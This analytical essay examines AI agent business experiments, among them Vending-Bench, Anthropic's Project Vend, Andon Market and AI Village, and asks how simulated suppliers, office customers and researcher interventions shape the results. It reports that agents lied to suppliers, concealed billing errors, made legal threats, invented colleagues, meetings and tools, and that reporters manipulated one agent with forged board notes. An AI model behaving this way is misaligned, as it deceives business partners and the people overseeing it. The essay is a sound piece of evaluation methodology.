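An agent chooses whether to lie, and the simulator determines what happens next. The evidence on whether agents lie is fairly good, because Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule excludes honest mistakes caused by poor memory.

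Models also behave differently under the same rules. Andon Labs found no deception of suppliers by Opus 4.8, and reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied. Lying returned with the next Claude model. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 told a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price, when no such offer existed. All of these models had access to a gullible supplier, so the supplier's gullibility cannot explain why only some of them lied.

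The environment still pushes the agent towards lying. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6's only instruction was to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, though the prompt that Andon Labs prints for Vending-Bench 2 is longer. That prompt also tells the agent that the bank balance is the sole measure of its performance. A shop manager with those instructions might be less truthful than one whose employer also cared about its reputation.

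Petersson argues that the simulation merely creates incentives like those of real life. He compares it with tax fraud, which is profitable for people who get away with it. The comparison is fair, but tax fraud also carries a risk of getting caught, and a faithful simulation would need to include that risk. A supplier that never checks anything removes it. The fraudulent wholesalers can penalize an agent that trusts too much, but the published description includes no comparable penalty for an agent that cheats its suppliers.

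The missing risk may also affect whether a model chooses to lie. Andon Labs judged that when Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, it did so because it feared the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reasoned about ethics. A model like Sonnet 4.5 might stay honest with any supplier, but a model that is honest only because it fears being caught could start lying once it learned that nobody checks. The second model's record therefore depends much more on how the simulator treats liars.

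It is harder to tell whether lying raises the final score. Opus 4.7, which deceived suppliers, talked them down to about half the prices that the more honest Opus 4.8 accepted. But Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty, overpaid fraudsters and rewrote the same strategy notes about a hundred times per run. In the same talk, Petersson said it did poorly because Anthropic had removed some training in business skills. A model with weaker business skills would pay more for its stock even if it lied freely.

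GPT-6 Astra finished first without lying, ahead of GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5, which all lied, so honest bargaining can evidently win this benchmark. Lying may still help a model that bargains less well. The published scores can't rule that out because the models differ in so many other ways.

Some of the misconduct exploits suppliers' mistakes rather than their trust. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had never charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. A real wholesaler would probably find some of these errors when it reconciled its accounts, and the customer would then face a bill or lose the supplier. The dishonest choice is still evidence about the agent, but the profit from it is a poor guide to what such a policy would earn in a business with an auditor.

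### What a real supplier might have told Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku made its legal threats in the first version of Vending-Bench, where nobody had told the suppliers to cheat. It threatened a supplier called Adrian Everett, who had in fact sent the goods.

The demand for $30,926.50 consists of the $272.50 order, $154 in fees for 77 days, and an invented $30,500 for the destruction of the business. By message 1,781, the agent was counting 124 days and claiming $54,520.50. Subtracting the order and 124 days of fees leaves exactly $54,000, so the agent was still counting the small sums accurately.

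In the email with the one-second deadline, the agent complains that the supplier's response was evasive, so Everett had apparently answered. Backlund and Petersson don't print the answers. They describe giving GPT-4o facts about the firm and the agent's request, but no delivery record. If GPT-4o had no such record, it could only apologise or promise to look into the matter, so "evasive" would be a fair description.

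A real supplier would have looked up the order and told the customer when and where the driver left it. That might have ended the dispute in its first week. But the simulation already emails the agent when goods reach its storage, and Haiku had either missed that email or failed to conclude from it that the order had arrived. It could have done the same with a supplier's proof of delivery.

A real supplier that received daily threats would eventually do something other than reply by email, such as ignore them, phone the customer or pass them to a lawyer. GPT-4o, which played the supplier, could only send another email. Its endless polite replies may have kept the quarrel going, much as the automatic reminders prolonged the run that ended with the FBI.

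The worst language in the longer trace appears in Haiku's instructions to its sub-agent, not in its messages to the supplier. At messages 1,319 and 1,781, Haiku ordered a "nuclear" legal campaign with a small-claims filing and a press release. (Backlund and Petersson number the one-second email 1,460 in one excerpt and 1,081 in another, so it is unclear whether it came before the first of these orders.) The sub-agent had tools to stock the machine, collect cash, set prices and count the machine's contents, but none to sue anyone. It could have put the missing goods on sale if Haiku had asked.

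A human worker with these orders would very likely have said so. The excerpts don't include the sub-agent's replies, but those replies did not stop the campaign. For this part of the episode, a more realistic worker might have helped more than a more realistic supplier.

Petersson doubts that the suppliers caused these breakdowns. He pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution that the suppliers were not hostile and that different companies' models reacted to failure in different ways. Those differences support him on the tone of the emails, which must come largely from the model. But the suppliers may still have contributed, because a supplier can prolong a misunderstanding without being hostile if it lacks the information needed to clear it up.

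### How simulated people differ from real ones

Researchers have directly compared simulated and real customers more often than simulated and real suppliers. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes one comparison in which many simulated users were too polite and forgiving.

Caban cites an experiment in which agents' success rates depended on which model played the shopper. The experiment compared simulators only with one another, so it does not measure how closely any of them matches a real shopper. If all the simulators were too agreeable, averaging their results would not correct for that.

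Neither experiment tested suppliers. A user who wants help and a wholesaler who wants a profit have different reasons to be agreeable, so a language model may imitate one better than the other. Zhu and Chang's simulated hotel market included sellers, but language models played both the sellers and the buyers, so it offers no human behavior for comparison.

If the politeness carries over to wholesalers, simulated suppliers will concede too much, accept too many excuses and tolerate abusive customers for too long, which would make lying and threatening look safer than they are. Vending-Bench 2 works against this by making some suppliers dishonest and the rest keen to bargain. But a supplier can bargain hard and still believe whatever it reads, and the refusal and the matched quote in the Opus 5.5 run are consistent with a supplier that does both.

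The gap is easier to see with customers. In his talk, Petersson conceded that even a careful simulation cannot perfectly reproduce how customers behave. The formula includes nothing like the café customer with the 99% discount or the influencer who wanted something free. Andon Labs met both only after it opened a shop to the public. A profitable year in Vending-Bench is good evidence that an agent can set prices and keep a machine stocked, but very little evidence that it can refuse a person's requests.

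## Check the people who played parts

Project Vend replaced parts of Vending-Bench's simulation with people. Backlund said on Latent Space that the founders kept almost exactly the same code and swapped out the simulated pieces, and Petersson recalled that the first version took about three days. Andon Labs staff replaced the language model that had written the suppliers' emails, and Anthropic employees replaced the sales formula. Claudius knew that its customers were Anthropic employees but not that its suppliers were Andon Labs staff.

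### What Claudius had to go on

Anthropic published part of the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and described the tools. The table compares the excerpt and the descriptions with the actual arrangement.

| Claudius's information | Actual arrangement |
|---|---|
| It owned a vending machine that held about 10 products per slot | The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top |
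| It could buy products from wholesalers | Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler |
| Andon Labs did physical work for an hourly fee and answered questions for free | True, but Andon Labs also sold it the goods |
| It could send email | The email tool could not send real email |
| It was interacting by email | It was interacting through Slack |
| It had an owner's name and a "home office" at the address of its main inventory | It was software, with no use for an office |
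| It was "a digital agent" | True |

Some of these mismatches look left over from Vending-Bench. Slots suit a simulated machine better than a refrigerator, and agents in Vending-Bench did business by email, so the founders may not have rewritten every line in those three days. Anthropic calls parts of the set-up "somewhat deceptive" and gives as its example the Slack mismatch, which it says Claudius discovered. It doesn't specify which conversations Claudius mistook for email, but Claudius may have mistaken only some of them, since Anthropic also lists Slack as the tool for talking to customers.

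Accounts of the wholesaler differ slightly. Lewis-Kraus writes in *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article, that Claudius's messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs staff first as a precaution, which suggests that some then went on to real firms. Anthropic's description rules that out, because the tool could not send real email. Anthropic ran the project, so its version is probably more accurate. In both accounts, Claudius didn't know about the arrangement.

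Andon Labs played the wholesaler, and the prompt also invited Claudius to ask the company questions for free. If Claudius had asked whether a price was fair, it would have been asking the seller. Anthropic reports no such exchange. It also doesn't report what Andon Labs charged for the goods or how staff chose those prices, so "below cost" means below whatever Andon Labs charged. If Andon Labs charged what it had paid, the losses were as real as with any other supplier. Claudius could also check prices online, because its web search was real.

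The double role matters more when something goes wrong. A shopkeeper whose order is late can ask the wholesaler when it shipped and the delivery worker whether it arrived, then compare the answers, but Claudius would have got both answers from the same company.

### The invented colleague and the blue blazer

The strangest episode of phase one began on the afternoon of 31 March 2025. This was about halfway through the run, judging by the dates on a chart of Claudius's net worth, which runs from 13 March to 17 April and is described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*.

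Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking plans with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius replied in an annoyed tone and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

Lewis-Kraus seems to describe the same quarrel, and adds that it followed complaints from several customers about unfilled orders. Claudius emailed the management of Andon Labs about the "unprofessional language and tone" of an employee who should have been helping, and said it had phoned the main office to complain. Backlund replied that Claudius had hallucinated the call and that the company didn't have a main office. Claudius then said it had visited in person to sign the first contract, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, which is the home address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons.

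On the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

At some point Claudius realised that it was April Fool's Day. Its private notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security, where it was told that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees and went back to running the shop. No such meeting took place, and Anthropic says no part of the episode was a prank.

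The emails to security could not reach anyone outside the test, and neither could the emails to the FBI in Vending-Bench. But in Project Vend the agent invented an answer, and this false memory seems to have ended its confusion.

### What could have set it off

Anthropic says that it doesn't understand what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. Several explanations are possible, and they make different predictions.

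Of the possible explanations, only inconsistent staging would make the episode an artifact of the test. If it was the cause, the trouble should have started when Claudius ran into something false about its world, and its confusion should have centred on the false parts. The start of the episode fits this fairly well, because the quarrel was about restocking and about who worked at Andon Labs, the company whose role Claudius only partly knew. If the orders really were late, the people Claudius blamed may also have been playing the wholesaler that hadn't filled them, and they could not have explained this without giving up the pretence.

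The timing fits this explanation less well. Andon Labs had secretly been the wholesaler from the start, but Claudius traded for more than two weeks before anything strange happened. Claudius then recovered on 1 April, though Anthropic doesn't report that anyone revealed the arrangement that day. The Slack mismatch could explain the timing if Claudius noticed it on 31 March, but Anthropic doesn't say when Claudius discovered it. The staging also gave Claudius no reason to think it had a body.

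The prompt explains that last point better. It gave Claudius an owner's name and a home office, and a business owner with an office may well sign contracts in person and wear a tie. If the prompt was responsible, we would expect such claims whenever a conversation turned to meetings or deliveries. But the same prompt was presumably in place for the whole run, and Anthropic describes only one such episode. The prompt also said "You are a digital agent", so Claudius should have known it couldn't do these things. The prompt may therefore explain why Claudius's confusion took this form, but it can't easily explain the timing.

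Anthropic draws a lesson about long contexts, meaning very long message histories. The shop's full history would not fit in the model's context window, so Claudius relied on notes, and Anthropic lists learning and memory among Claudius's substantial problems. An agent that has lost the record of a conversation may invent a plausible one, which would explain the made-up conversation with Sarah. Its false statements then stay in its context and make further ones more likely, which would explain how it went overnight from a mistaken name to a false claim about signing a contract.

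If length alone were the cause, though, the trouble should have become more frequent as the history grew. Claudius kept trading for about two more weeks after 1 April, and Anthropic reports no relapse and no memory reset. The original Vending-Bench found only a weak link between full memory and failure, which is another reason for doubt, although that was a different test with different models.

Chance is harder to rule out. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it will occasionally produce an unlikely sentence and then have to continue from it. On this view, the model invented Sarah by chance, and everything after was an attempt to stay consistent with her. If so, a rerun from the morning of 31 March would usually pass without incident, but nobody has reported one. Chance also doesn't explain why all the inventions implied that the model was a human being with colleagues,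 a telephone and clothes.

A model that has read many April Fool's jokes might start behaving oddly on 1 April without ever writing down the reason. A two-day episode placed at random in the chart's 36 days would have about a 6% chance of including 1 April. That is low enough to be suspicious, but people also notice coincidences after the fact, and the invented conversation came the day before. The date makes more sense as the model's way out of the episode, and perhaps as encouragement for the blazer claim, than as the trigger.

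Later agents offer some evidence about which of these matters most. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes an agent, running on the small OpenAI model gpt-oss-20b, that told Petersson a pricing team kept its prices fair. When Petersson asked for names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had none, then gave him four, including Alex Martinez and Luis Gomez.

Another agent, running on GPT-5, told Backlund that it used a script to fill Amazon shopping carts. The script didn't exist. When Backlund doubted the claim, the agent named the script and listed its inputs. He then threatened a shutdown, and the agent offered to stop using the script.

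These agents invented colleagues and tools, and one added detail when questioned, much as Claudius did with Backlund. They came from a different company and worked in a later version of the set-up. According to Andon Labs, almost all the deception it found involved making something up to please a customer. This suggests that many models share this habit, and that the invention of Sarah seems fairly ordinary.

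However, none of these agents is reported to have mistaken itself for a human. Most likely, Claudius invented a conversation, as such agents often do, and when a real person contradicted it, it defended the invention with details that suited the business owner in its prompt. The hidden wholesaler may have helped cause the quarrel. But there is little sign that it made Claudius believe it had a body, and the evidence doesn't support calling the whole episode an artifact of the staging.

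### Customers who enjoyed testing it

The case for blaming the test environment is stronger when it comes to the customers. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, wondered when he first read about the set-up whether Anthropic's staff could be trusted not to trick the machine, and it turned out they could not. Lewis-Kraus reports that one employee asked Claudius for browser cookies to eat, Everclear (a very strong spirit) and meth, and that another asked about broadswords and flails. Claudius replied that medieval weapons weren't suitable for a vending machine.

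Claudius also refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. The same customers, on the same Slack channel, were much more successful when they asked for discounts. This contrast is useful because only the subject of the requests changed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but nobody had trained Claudius to refuse requests for discounts.

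Employees talked Claudius into issuing numerous discount codes, and many others then used them to lower prices it had already quoted. According to Lewis-Kraus, employees made up some of the codes, and one employee got 100% off. Claudius gave away a bag of crisps as well as the tungsten cube.

The tungsten cubes began as one light-hearted request. Tungsten is about as dense as gold, so a small cube is surprisingly heavy, and soon many employees wanted one. Claudius named the new line "specialty metal items" and quoted prices without doing any research. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in Claudius's net worth to buying many cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. Lewis-Kraus writes that a sale of cubes cut Claudius's net worth by 17% on one day in April.

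Backlund said the founders expected Claudius to choose snacks, watch which ones sold and try new ones, and that they hadn't designed the shop for special orders. An ordinary vending machine doesn't take requests, but Slack let every customer ask for anything and then argue about the price. Even polite customers would therefore have put Claudius in a position its designers hadn't prepared it for.

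The location pushed Claudius the same way. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 beside an employee refrigerator that had the same drink for free. A customer pointed this out, but Claudius changed nothing. Few shops compete with free goods, so poor Coke sales there would be weak evidence about Claudius's skill at pricing. Ignoring the warning was still a mistake. The free drinks also made unusual goods the obvious thing to sell, and Claudius knew least about the prices of those goods.

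One failure doesn't fit the usual explanation that training as an assistant made the model too eager to please. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Petersson, who also blames the assistant training, had wanted an entrepreneur that might stock a product if five other people requested it too. Claudius acted a little more like that entrepreneur here, but an eager assistant would have accepted the offer and made $85 before fees.

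The offer may have been a joke, and Claudius may even have treated it as one. But a shopkeeper could have found out whether it was serious by asking for payment first.

### The reporters

Anthropic's employees eventually got used to having an AI shop in the office and tried fewer tricks on it. Anthropic wanted an adversarial environment that it didn't control, so in late 2025 it lent Claudius to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where reporters tested the set-ups from both phases.

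PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel and twice persuaded Claudius to cut every price to zero. The first time, they convinced it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they forged notes of a board meeting suspending its AI supervisor's authority. Claudius also approved a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live betta fish, which all arrived and were given away. It ended more than $1,000 in debt. Wilkins, in *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, reports that the team stopped the test after three weeks.

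The two methods deserve different weight. Arguing that a vending machine should be communist takes no special access or false documents, so anyone could try it at a machine with a chat window. Forging board notes is closer to fraud. Someone who used them to get a PlayStation from an ordinary business would risk trouble with the police, whereas the reporters had permission and were working on a story. An agent that believes a forged document has still made a mistake, but it would encounter forgeries less often in ordinary trade.

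The newsroom result is easier to interpret alongside the results at Anthropic in the same phase, where Claudius became much better at good-faith business. It found goods reliably and set prices that left a profit, but adversarial employees could still exploit it. This is the closest thing in Project Vend to a comparison between kinds of customer, and it suggests that competence with honest buyers and resistance to dishonest ones can improve at different rates. However, Anthropic doesn't publish separate figures for the two groups, and deciding which employees were acting in good faith required judgment.

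### What ordinary shoppers would have exposed

Several phase-one failures did not depend on mischievous customers. For a time, Claudius told people to send payments to an account it had made up, which any honest customer would have discovered when trying to pay. It raised a price because of high demand only once, increasing Sumo Citrus from $2.50 to $2.95. Claudius also priced metal cubes without looking up what they cost, so a polite buyer could have received the same below-cost price as someone who asked for one as a joke.

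Claudius would have lost less money to discounts if its customers had been ordinary shoppers. Some shoppers ask for money off, but few keep asking for weeks, and fewer invent a discount code. Claudius would probably have given in to the ones who did, but it would have had far fewer chances to do so.

Anthropic's employees also helped the shop in ways that ordinary customers would not. They told Claudius that its employee discount made no sense and warned it about the free Coke. One suggested taking pre-orders for specialised items, which Claudius turned into a "Custom Concierge" service. Employees were probably also more honest at the checkout. The office shop had open baskets and let customers check themselves out, whereas Petersson thought a machine in a public place would be vandalised. So these customers made Claudius look worse in negotiations but may have made it look better elsewhere.

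An incident at one of Andon Labs' other machines shows how a mild request and a hostile one can combine. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a Happy Hour at which everything cost $1, including special orders. A customer whom the report calls Mark found nothing he wanted in stock and asked to buy credit for later. The request was reasonable, but the agent offered $50 of credit for $1. Another customer, Ben, then paid $1,000 for a thousand of these credits, worth $50,000 in future goods.

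An ordinary shopper could have received Mark's offer, and the shop would have lost $49. Ben turned that into $49,000. The agent quoted a third customer $1 for a Tesla Cybertruck. Its own accounts eventually showed goods worth about $493,345 against $40 of revenue, and it cancelled the Happy Hour orders after someone questioned whether it could afford them. The agent's judgement was terrible regardless of who was asking, but the size of the loss reflects Ben's behaviour more than the agent's judgement.

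No machine in that group made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon Labs. These results don't separate the model's effect on profit from the customers' effect, because all seven machines stood in offices much like Anthropic's. On Latent Space, Petersson called the range of people "very narrow". Adding more such offices would only add more of the same unusual kind of customer.

Andon Market has a different public, and its reported failures are different too. Claudius charged too little, whereas The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with no price tags and prices that seemed steep even for the city. It was also full of candles. Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices* lists too many toilet seat covers and a lack of window displays among Luna's mistakes. According to Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO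 of Andon Market*, Luna stocks tungsten cubes as well, so an AI shop can end up with them without an office full of people egging it on. (Luna may have got the idea from published accounts of Claudius.)

By September, the shop's main problem was a lack of customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. It also quotes an IEEE Spectrum article in which two people came in during the first hour of a shift and bought nothing. Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 in five months, a loss of about $8,000 a month, which fits the gap between costs and sales in Luna's estimate.

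Some of Luna's failures had little to do with customers. It lost track of its scheduling tool, began keeping the rota in its own files, and left the shop closed at weekends even though it had scheduled staff. When it was asked about this, it said it wanted to give the team a break. Like Claudius's April Fool's story, this was a tidy explanation for the agent's mistake.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had similar trouble, and nobody had tricked Mona, the agent in charge. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

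These shops support the view that poor stock choices, bad memory and invented explanations would appear with ordinary customers. They provide much less evidence about discounts, because Luna runs on a newer model than Claudius did, its shop has human clerks, and too few people came in to put much pressure on its prices. One clerk, Felix Carson, told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and an AI had a checklist. A clerk like that deals with many of the people who might otherwise talk the agent into something.

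The visitors aren't quite ordinary customers either. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls the place part store and part social experiment, and many of the published accounts come from reporters who went because an AI was in charge. The SFGate reporter had to buy a root beer from Luna over a telephone receiver even though Carson was standing there, which might have sent someone who just wanted a drink to another shop.

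### Real shops have pranksters too

A defender of these experiments can rightly reply that hostile and joking customers exist in real life. A member of the public emailed the café in Stockholm about a supposed 99% discount, and any business that lets people chat with an AI should expect someone to try the same. Shops also deal with thieves, forged documents and people who return goods they have worn.

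The reply supports claims about what can go wrong. If an employee can get a free tungsten cube by asking, the weakness exists even though the employee was joking. The reply also supports the conclusion that nobody should let such an agent approve large purchases alone. At one of Andon Labs' machines, someone copied a staff member's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to agree to resell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent had little chance of telling the two people apart because the scaffold showed it only users' names. A human check stopped the purchase. A thief could use the same trick, so it was useful to discover it in a test.

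It does not support claims about how much an agent would lose, or how often it would give in. Losses from trickery depend on the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the cost of each success. The tests provide some evidence about the share that succeed. The number of attempts depends mostly on who the customers are, and it was high at Andon Labs' office machines.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in ten succeeds and costs the shop $20. With three attempts a day, the shop loses $42 a week. With one attempt a month, the same agent loses about 50 cents a week, and its owner might never notice. How often people try could therefore determine whether the same weakness ruins a shop or hardly matters.

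However, the number of attempts depends partly on how the agent responds. In phase one, customers soon cited discounts given to others when asking for their own, and an agent that rarely gave in would have discouraged people from trying. The problem could be worse for a public shop if a successful trick spread online. People who make money from a trick also have more reason to continue than office staff who do it for fun. The office results could therefore understate the losses of a large business with a chat window, even if they overstate those of a quiet kiosk.

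Anthropic's fairly narrow verdict on phase one was that it would not hire Claudius if it were expanding into the office vending market. The discounts count in full when judging Claudius for offices like Anthropic's, but the discount codes deserve much less weight for a station kiosk, where the invented payment account and the unresearched prices still count.

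## Count what the researchers did during the run

While Claudius ran the shop, Andon Labs staff and Anthropic employees traded with it, proposed ideas, stopped bad deals, reversed mistakes and rewrote its instructions. A nudge is a message, correction or change to the set-up by the researchers that steers the agent during a run. The automatic message that kept Claude going in Vending-Bench was a nudge, even though software sent it.

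Researchers can distort a result in four ways when they nudge an agent. They can suggest something the agent might never have tried, or correct something it might have continued. They can rescue the agent from the consequences of a failure, so the failure doesn't count against it. They can also redesign the test midway, so the results before and after the change come from different tests.

Some of the help came from colleagues who weren't running the experiment. Ordinary shops have helpful customers too, so whether this help is a problem depends on what claim the run is meant to support.

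### Whose idea was it?

An employee came up with the pre-order service that Claudius called "Custom Concierge." Anthropic lists it among the things Claudius did well, as an example of adapting to users. That is fair, but someone who heard only that an AI launched a concierge service would probably assume the AI thought of it.

Claudius's response to the $100 offer for Irn-Bru suggests that it wouldn't have come up with pre-orders, even with more time. The customer had practically placed a pre-order, and Claudius didn't take it.

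Anthropic also told Claudius that it could expand beyond ordinary office snacks and drinks to more unusual items. Without this permission, Claudius might have turned down the tungsten cubes, as it did the medieval weapons.

### The onion contract

During phase two, a product engineer asked Claudius about a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash, the chief executive agent, praised the idea and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price moved, one side would pay the other the difference. According to Anthropic, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. Seymour Cash then cancelled the plan and apologised.

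One employee proposed the onion futures deal, and the agents missed the legal problem with it until another employee pointed it out. They then dropped the plan. Nobody knows whether they would have noticed the problem before signing. The episode is therefore weak evidence about a shop whose customers would neither suggest such a deal nor know it was illegal.

A correction may not last, either. Claudius returned to offering discount codes within days of agreeing to stop. When an employee contradicted it about Sarah, its claims became stranger. An account that ends with the agent's apology can make a correction look more effective than it was.

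Andon Labs regularly corrected the agents at its office machines. It found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped counteract exploitative requests, whether the reminder came from staff or well-meaning customers. It also sent each agent a daily message asking it to reflect on its goals and actions. Andon Labs wanted to find out what the agents were aiming for, but the message may also have steered them. The agents gave away too much even with these reminders, so they would probably have done worse without them.

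### Failures that other people absorbed

Claudius held a vote to choose Seymour Cash's name, and an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee told Claudius that their entire part of the company had voted for this name, and Claudius believed it without evidence. After someone suggested changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business. The people overseeing Project Vend had to take back control and give it to Seymour Cash.

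Because the researchers stepped in, nobody knows what Claudius would have let its new boss do. It might have forgotten the election by the next morning, or handed over everything in the refrigerator. The episode shows that an employee could talk Claudius into a change of management, but the shop's accounts don't include any losses that would have followed.

The human check on every purchase throughout phase two worked in a similar way, as did the check that stopped the $5 MacBooks. The trace still contains the order the agent wanted to place, but the profit figures are harder to interpret because they describe an agent working with a human reviewer. Anthropic doesn't report how many orders the reviewers refused. If they refused none, the agent deserves the credit for its buying, but refusing one in ten could have prevented most of the losses.

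Andon Labs also describes a deployment in which human help came late. Customers wanted refunds, which staff processed by hand, and for some time the staff didn't respond. After about half an hour, a chief executive agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 was writing about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" in its reasoning and filling its files with useless notes and tasks. Andon Labs treats this as part of models' general tendency to escalate their language, and its other examples support that. But the agent also had a real problem that it couldn't solve, because only the staff could pay the refunds. A human manager would probably have had some way to return the money.

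At Andon Market, the founders had to sign the lease because software isn't a legal person, so that help doesn't hide a weakness in the model. Their help with permits might, because an agent can fill in forms and call the city. Luna might have got the permits alone, made mistakes or opened months late. Anyone who says that an AI opened a shop should mention this help, but it matters much less to a claim that the AI chose the stock.

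### Why phase two improved

Anthropic kept changing Claudius's shop throughout phase two. Besides the newer models, the customer database, the visible purchase costs and the chief executive, it gave Claudius tools for collecting payment before ordering and for setting reminders. It also rewrote the prompts and made Claudius follow stricter procedures. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit. Meanwhile, new branches opened and the customers in San Francisco grew tired of pressing for deals.

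A single number can give a misleading picture of the chief executive's record. Anthropic introduced Seymour Cash as chief executive to set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and to stop the giveaways. The number of discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop gave up the full price of the goods with each refund or credit. Seymour Cash approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, though it refused more than 100.

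Anthropic doesn't publish the dollar amounts, so the total cost of discounts, refunds and credits could have risen or fallen. In an invented example, a shop that gave 100 discounts of $5, ten refunds of $20 and ten credits of $20 would have given away $900. After the same percentage changes, it would give 20 discounts, 30 refunds and 20 credits, for a total of $1,100. If it had started with only two refunds and two credits, the total would have fallen from $580 to $300. Refunds and credits may have risen partly because the shop was selling more.

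Anthropic suspects that the business began to make money despite its chief executive, Seymour Cash, an agent that ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic wrote firmer prompts. Anthropic thinks the merchandise agent, Clothius, was more useful, partly because it had a separate job and let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

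Anthropic lists the procedures among the changes that helped most. In phase one, Claudius tended to answer a request with a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In phase two, its prompt told it to check both with its research tools first, and its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer. The procedures are a plausible cause of the improvement because they would explain the change in individual quotes as well as in profits. But they depended on the new research tools, and newer models may have followed these procedures more reliably than Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have.

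No machine kept the old set-up while the others changed, so there is nothing to compare the improvement with. Anthropic's profit chart also combines all the locations, so a better month could reflect a new location with new customers. The changes came too close together to separate their effects, even with perfect records of the dates.

The model and the tools may not have separate effects. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *Continual Harness*, where they had models play Pokémon, a series of role-playing video games. With the same scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early points in Pokémon Crystal in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Pokémon Emerald, they compared a minimal scaffold with one that let a model rewrite its own prompt, tools and notes as it played. The strongest model reached 98% of the milestones for $215 with the minimal scaffold,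 and all of them for $130 with the other. The weakest model, Flash-Lite, reached 20% with the minimal scaffold and between 3% and 13% with the other.

The same tools therefore helped one model and hurt another. If that also happens in shops, the new tools might have done little for the old Claudius, and how much the tools contributed would depend on the model.

### The Pokémon player that got a new tool

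Joel Zhang, an independent developer and co-author of *Continual Harness*, streamed Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, which it beat in May 2025. Zhang changed the scaffold during that first run. In the project's FAQ, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Zhang says these changes improved the agent's general reasoning and, with one exception, were never specific hints. In that case, Zhang told Gemini that a bug in the game meant it had to talk to a certain minor villain twice to get a key.

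A general improvement can still target a particular obstacle. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes a cave near the end of the game with four boulder-pushing puzzles. Gemini solved two alone but made slow progress on the others. Zhang then added a second copy of Gemini with a prompt that explained how boulders move and how to check a solution. The prompt did not contain the answers, but this copy solved some of the complex puzzles on the first attempt.

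Gemini might have finished the cave anyway, since it had already solved half the puzzles. Still, the completed game is evidence of what the model can do while its developer watches for places where it gets stuck. A customer who bought the same model to run a shop would need someone to watch it in the same way.

For the second run, Zhang wiped the agent's memory and started again with the tools already in place. Zhang planned to intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck, and then to fix the problem and restart the run, so a completed run couldn't include a mid-run repair. Gemini needed 17 attempts in the first run and five in the second to collect two required items in one area of the game. The drop is consistent with the better tools having helped, but with only one run of each kind, luck could explain part of it.

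### What the organisers told the AI Village agents

AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives agents from several AI companies their own computers, internet access and a group chat, and usually sets them a new goal each week. It publishes its policy on interventions. The agents run for about 20 hours a week, during which the organisers typically send one message announcing the goal and perhaps one to four more to steer the agents. They step in to fix technical faults, to explain things they forgot to mention and sometimes to bring the agents back to the goal. Readers can see the messages in the chat.

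In spring 2025, the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* says that they had first planned only the story. The organisers hinted that this was a little underwhelming, and the agents combined it with a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event. An agent running OpenAI's o3 took charge of finding a venue, invented a budget, and sent only one email to a venue in 26 days.

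By day 20, the organisers had asked the agents to stop searching and just pick a park. The o3 agent immediately chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, and 23 people came. The agents made the sign-up form, the slides and much of the publicity, and one of them recruited the host. But the event might well not have happened without the organisers' request, since the agents had shown no sign in the previous weeks of being about to book a room.

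The same agents ignored other messages. After o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people, humans repeatedly told the agents that the file had never existed, but the agents kept looking for it for four days. They probably followed the message about the park more easily because it replaced a task they couldn't do with one they could finish at once.

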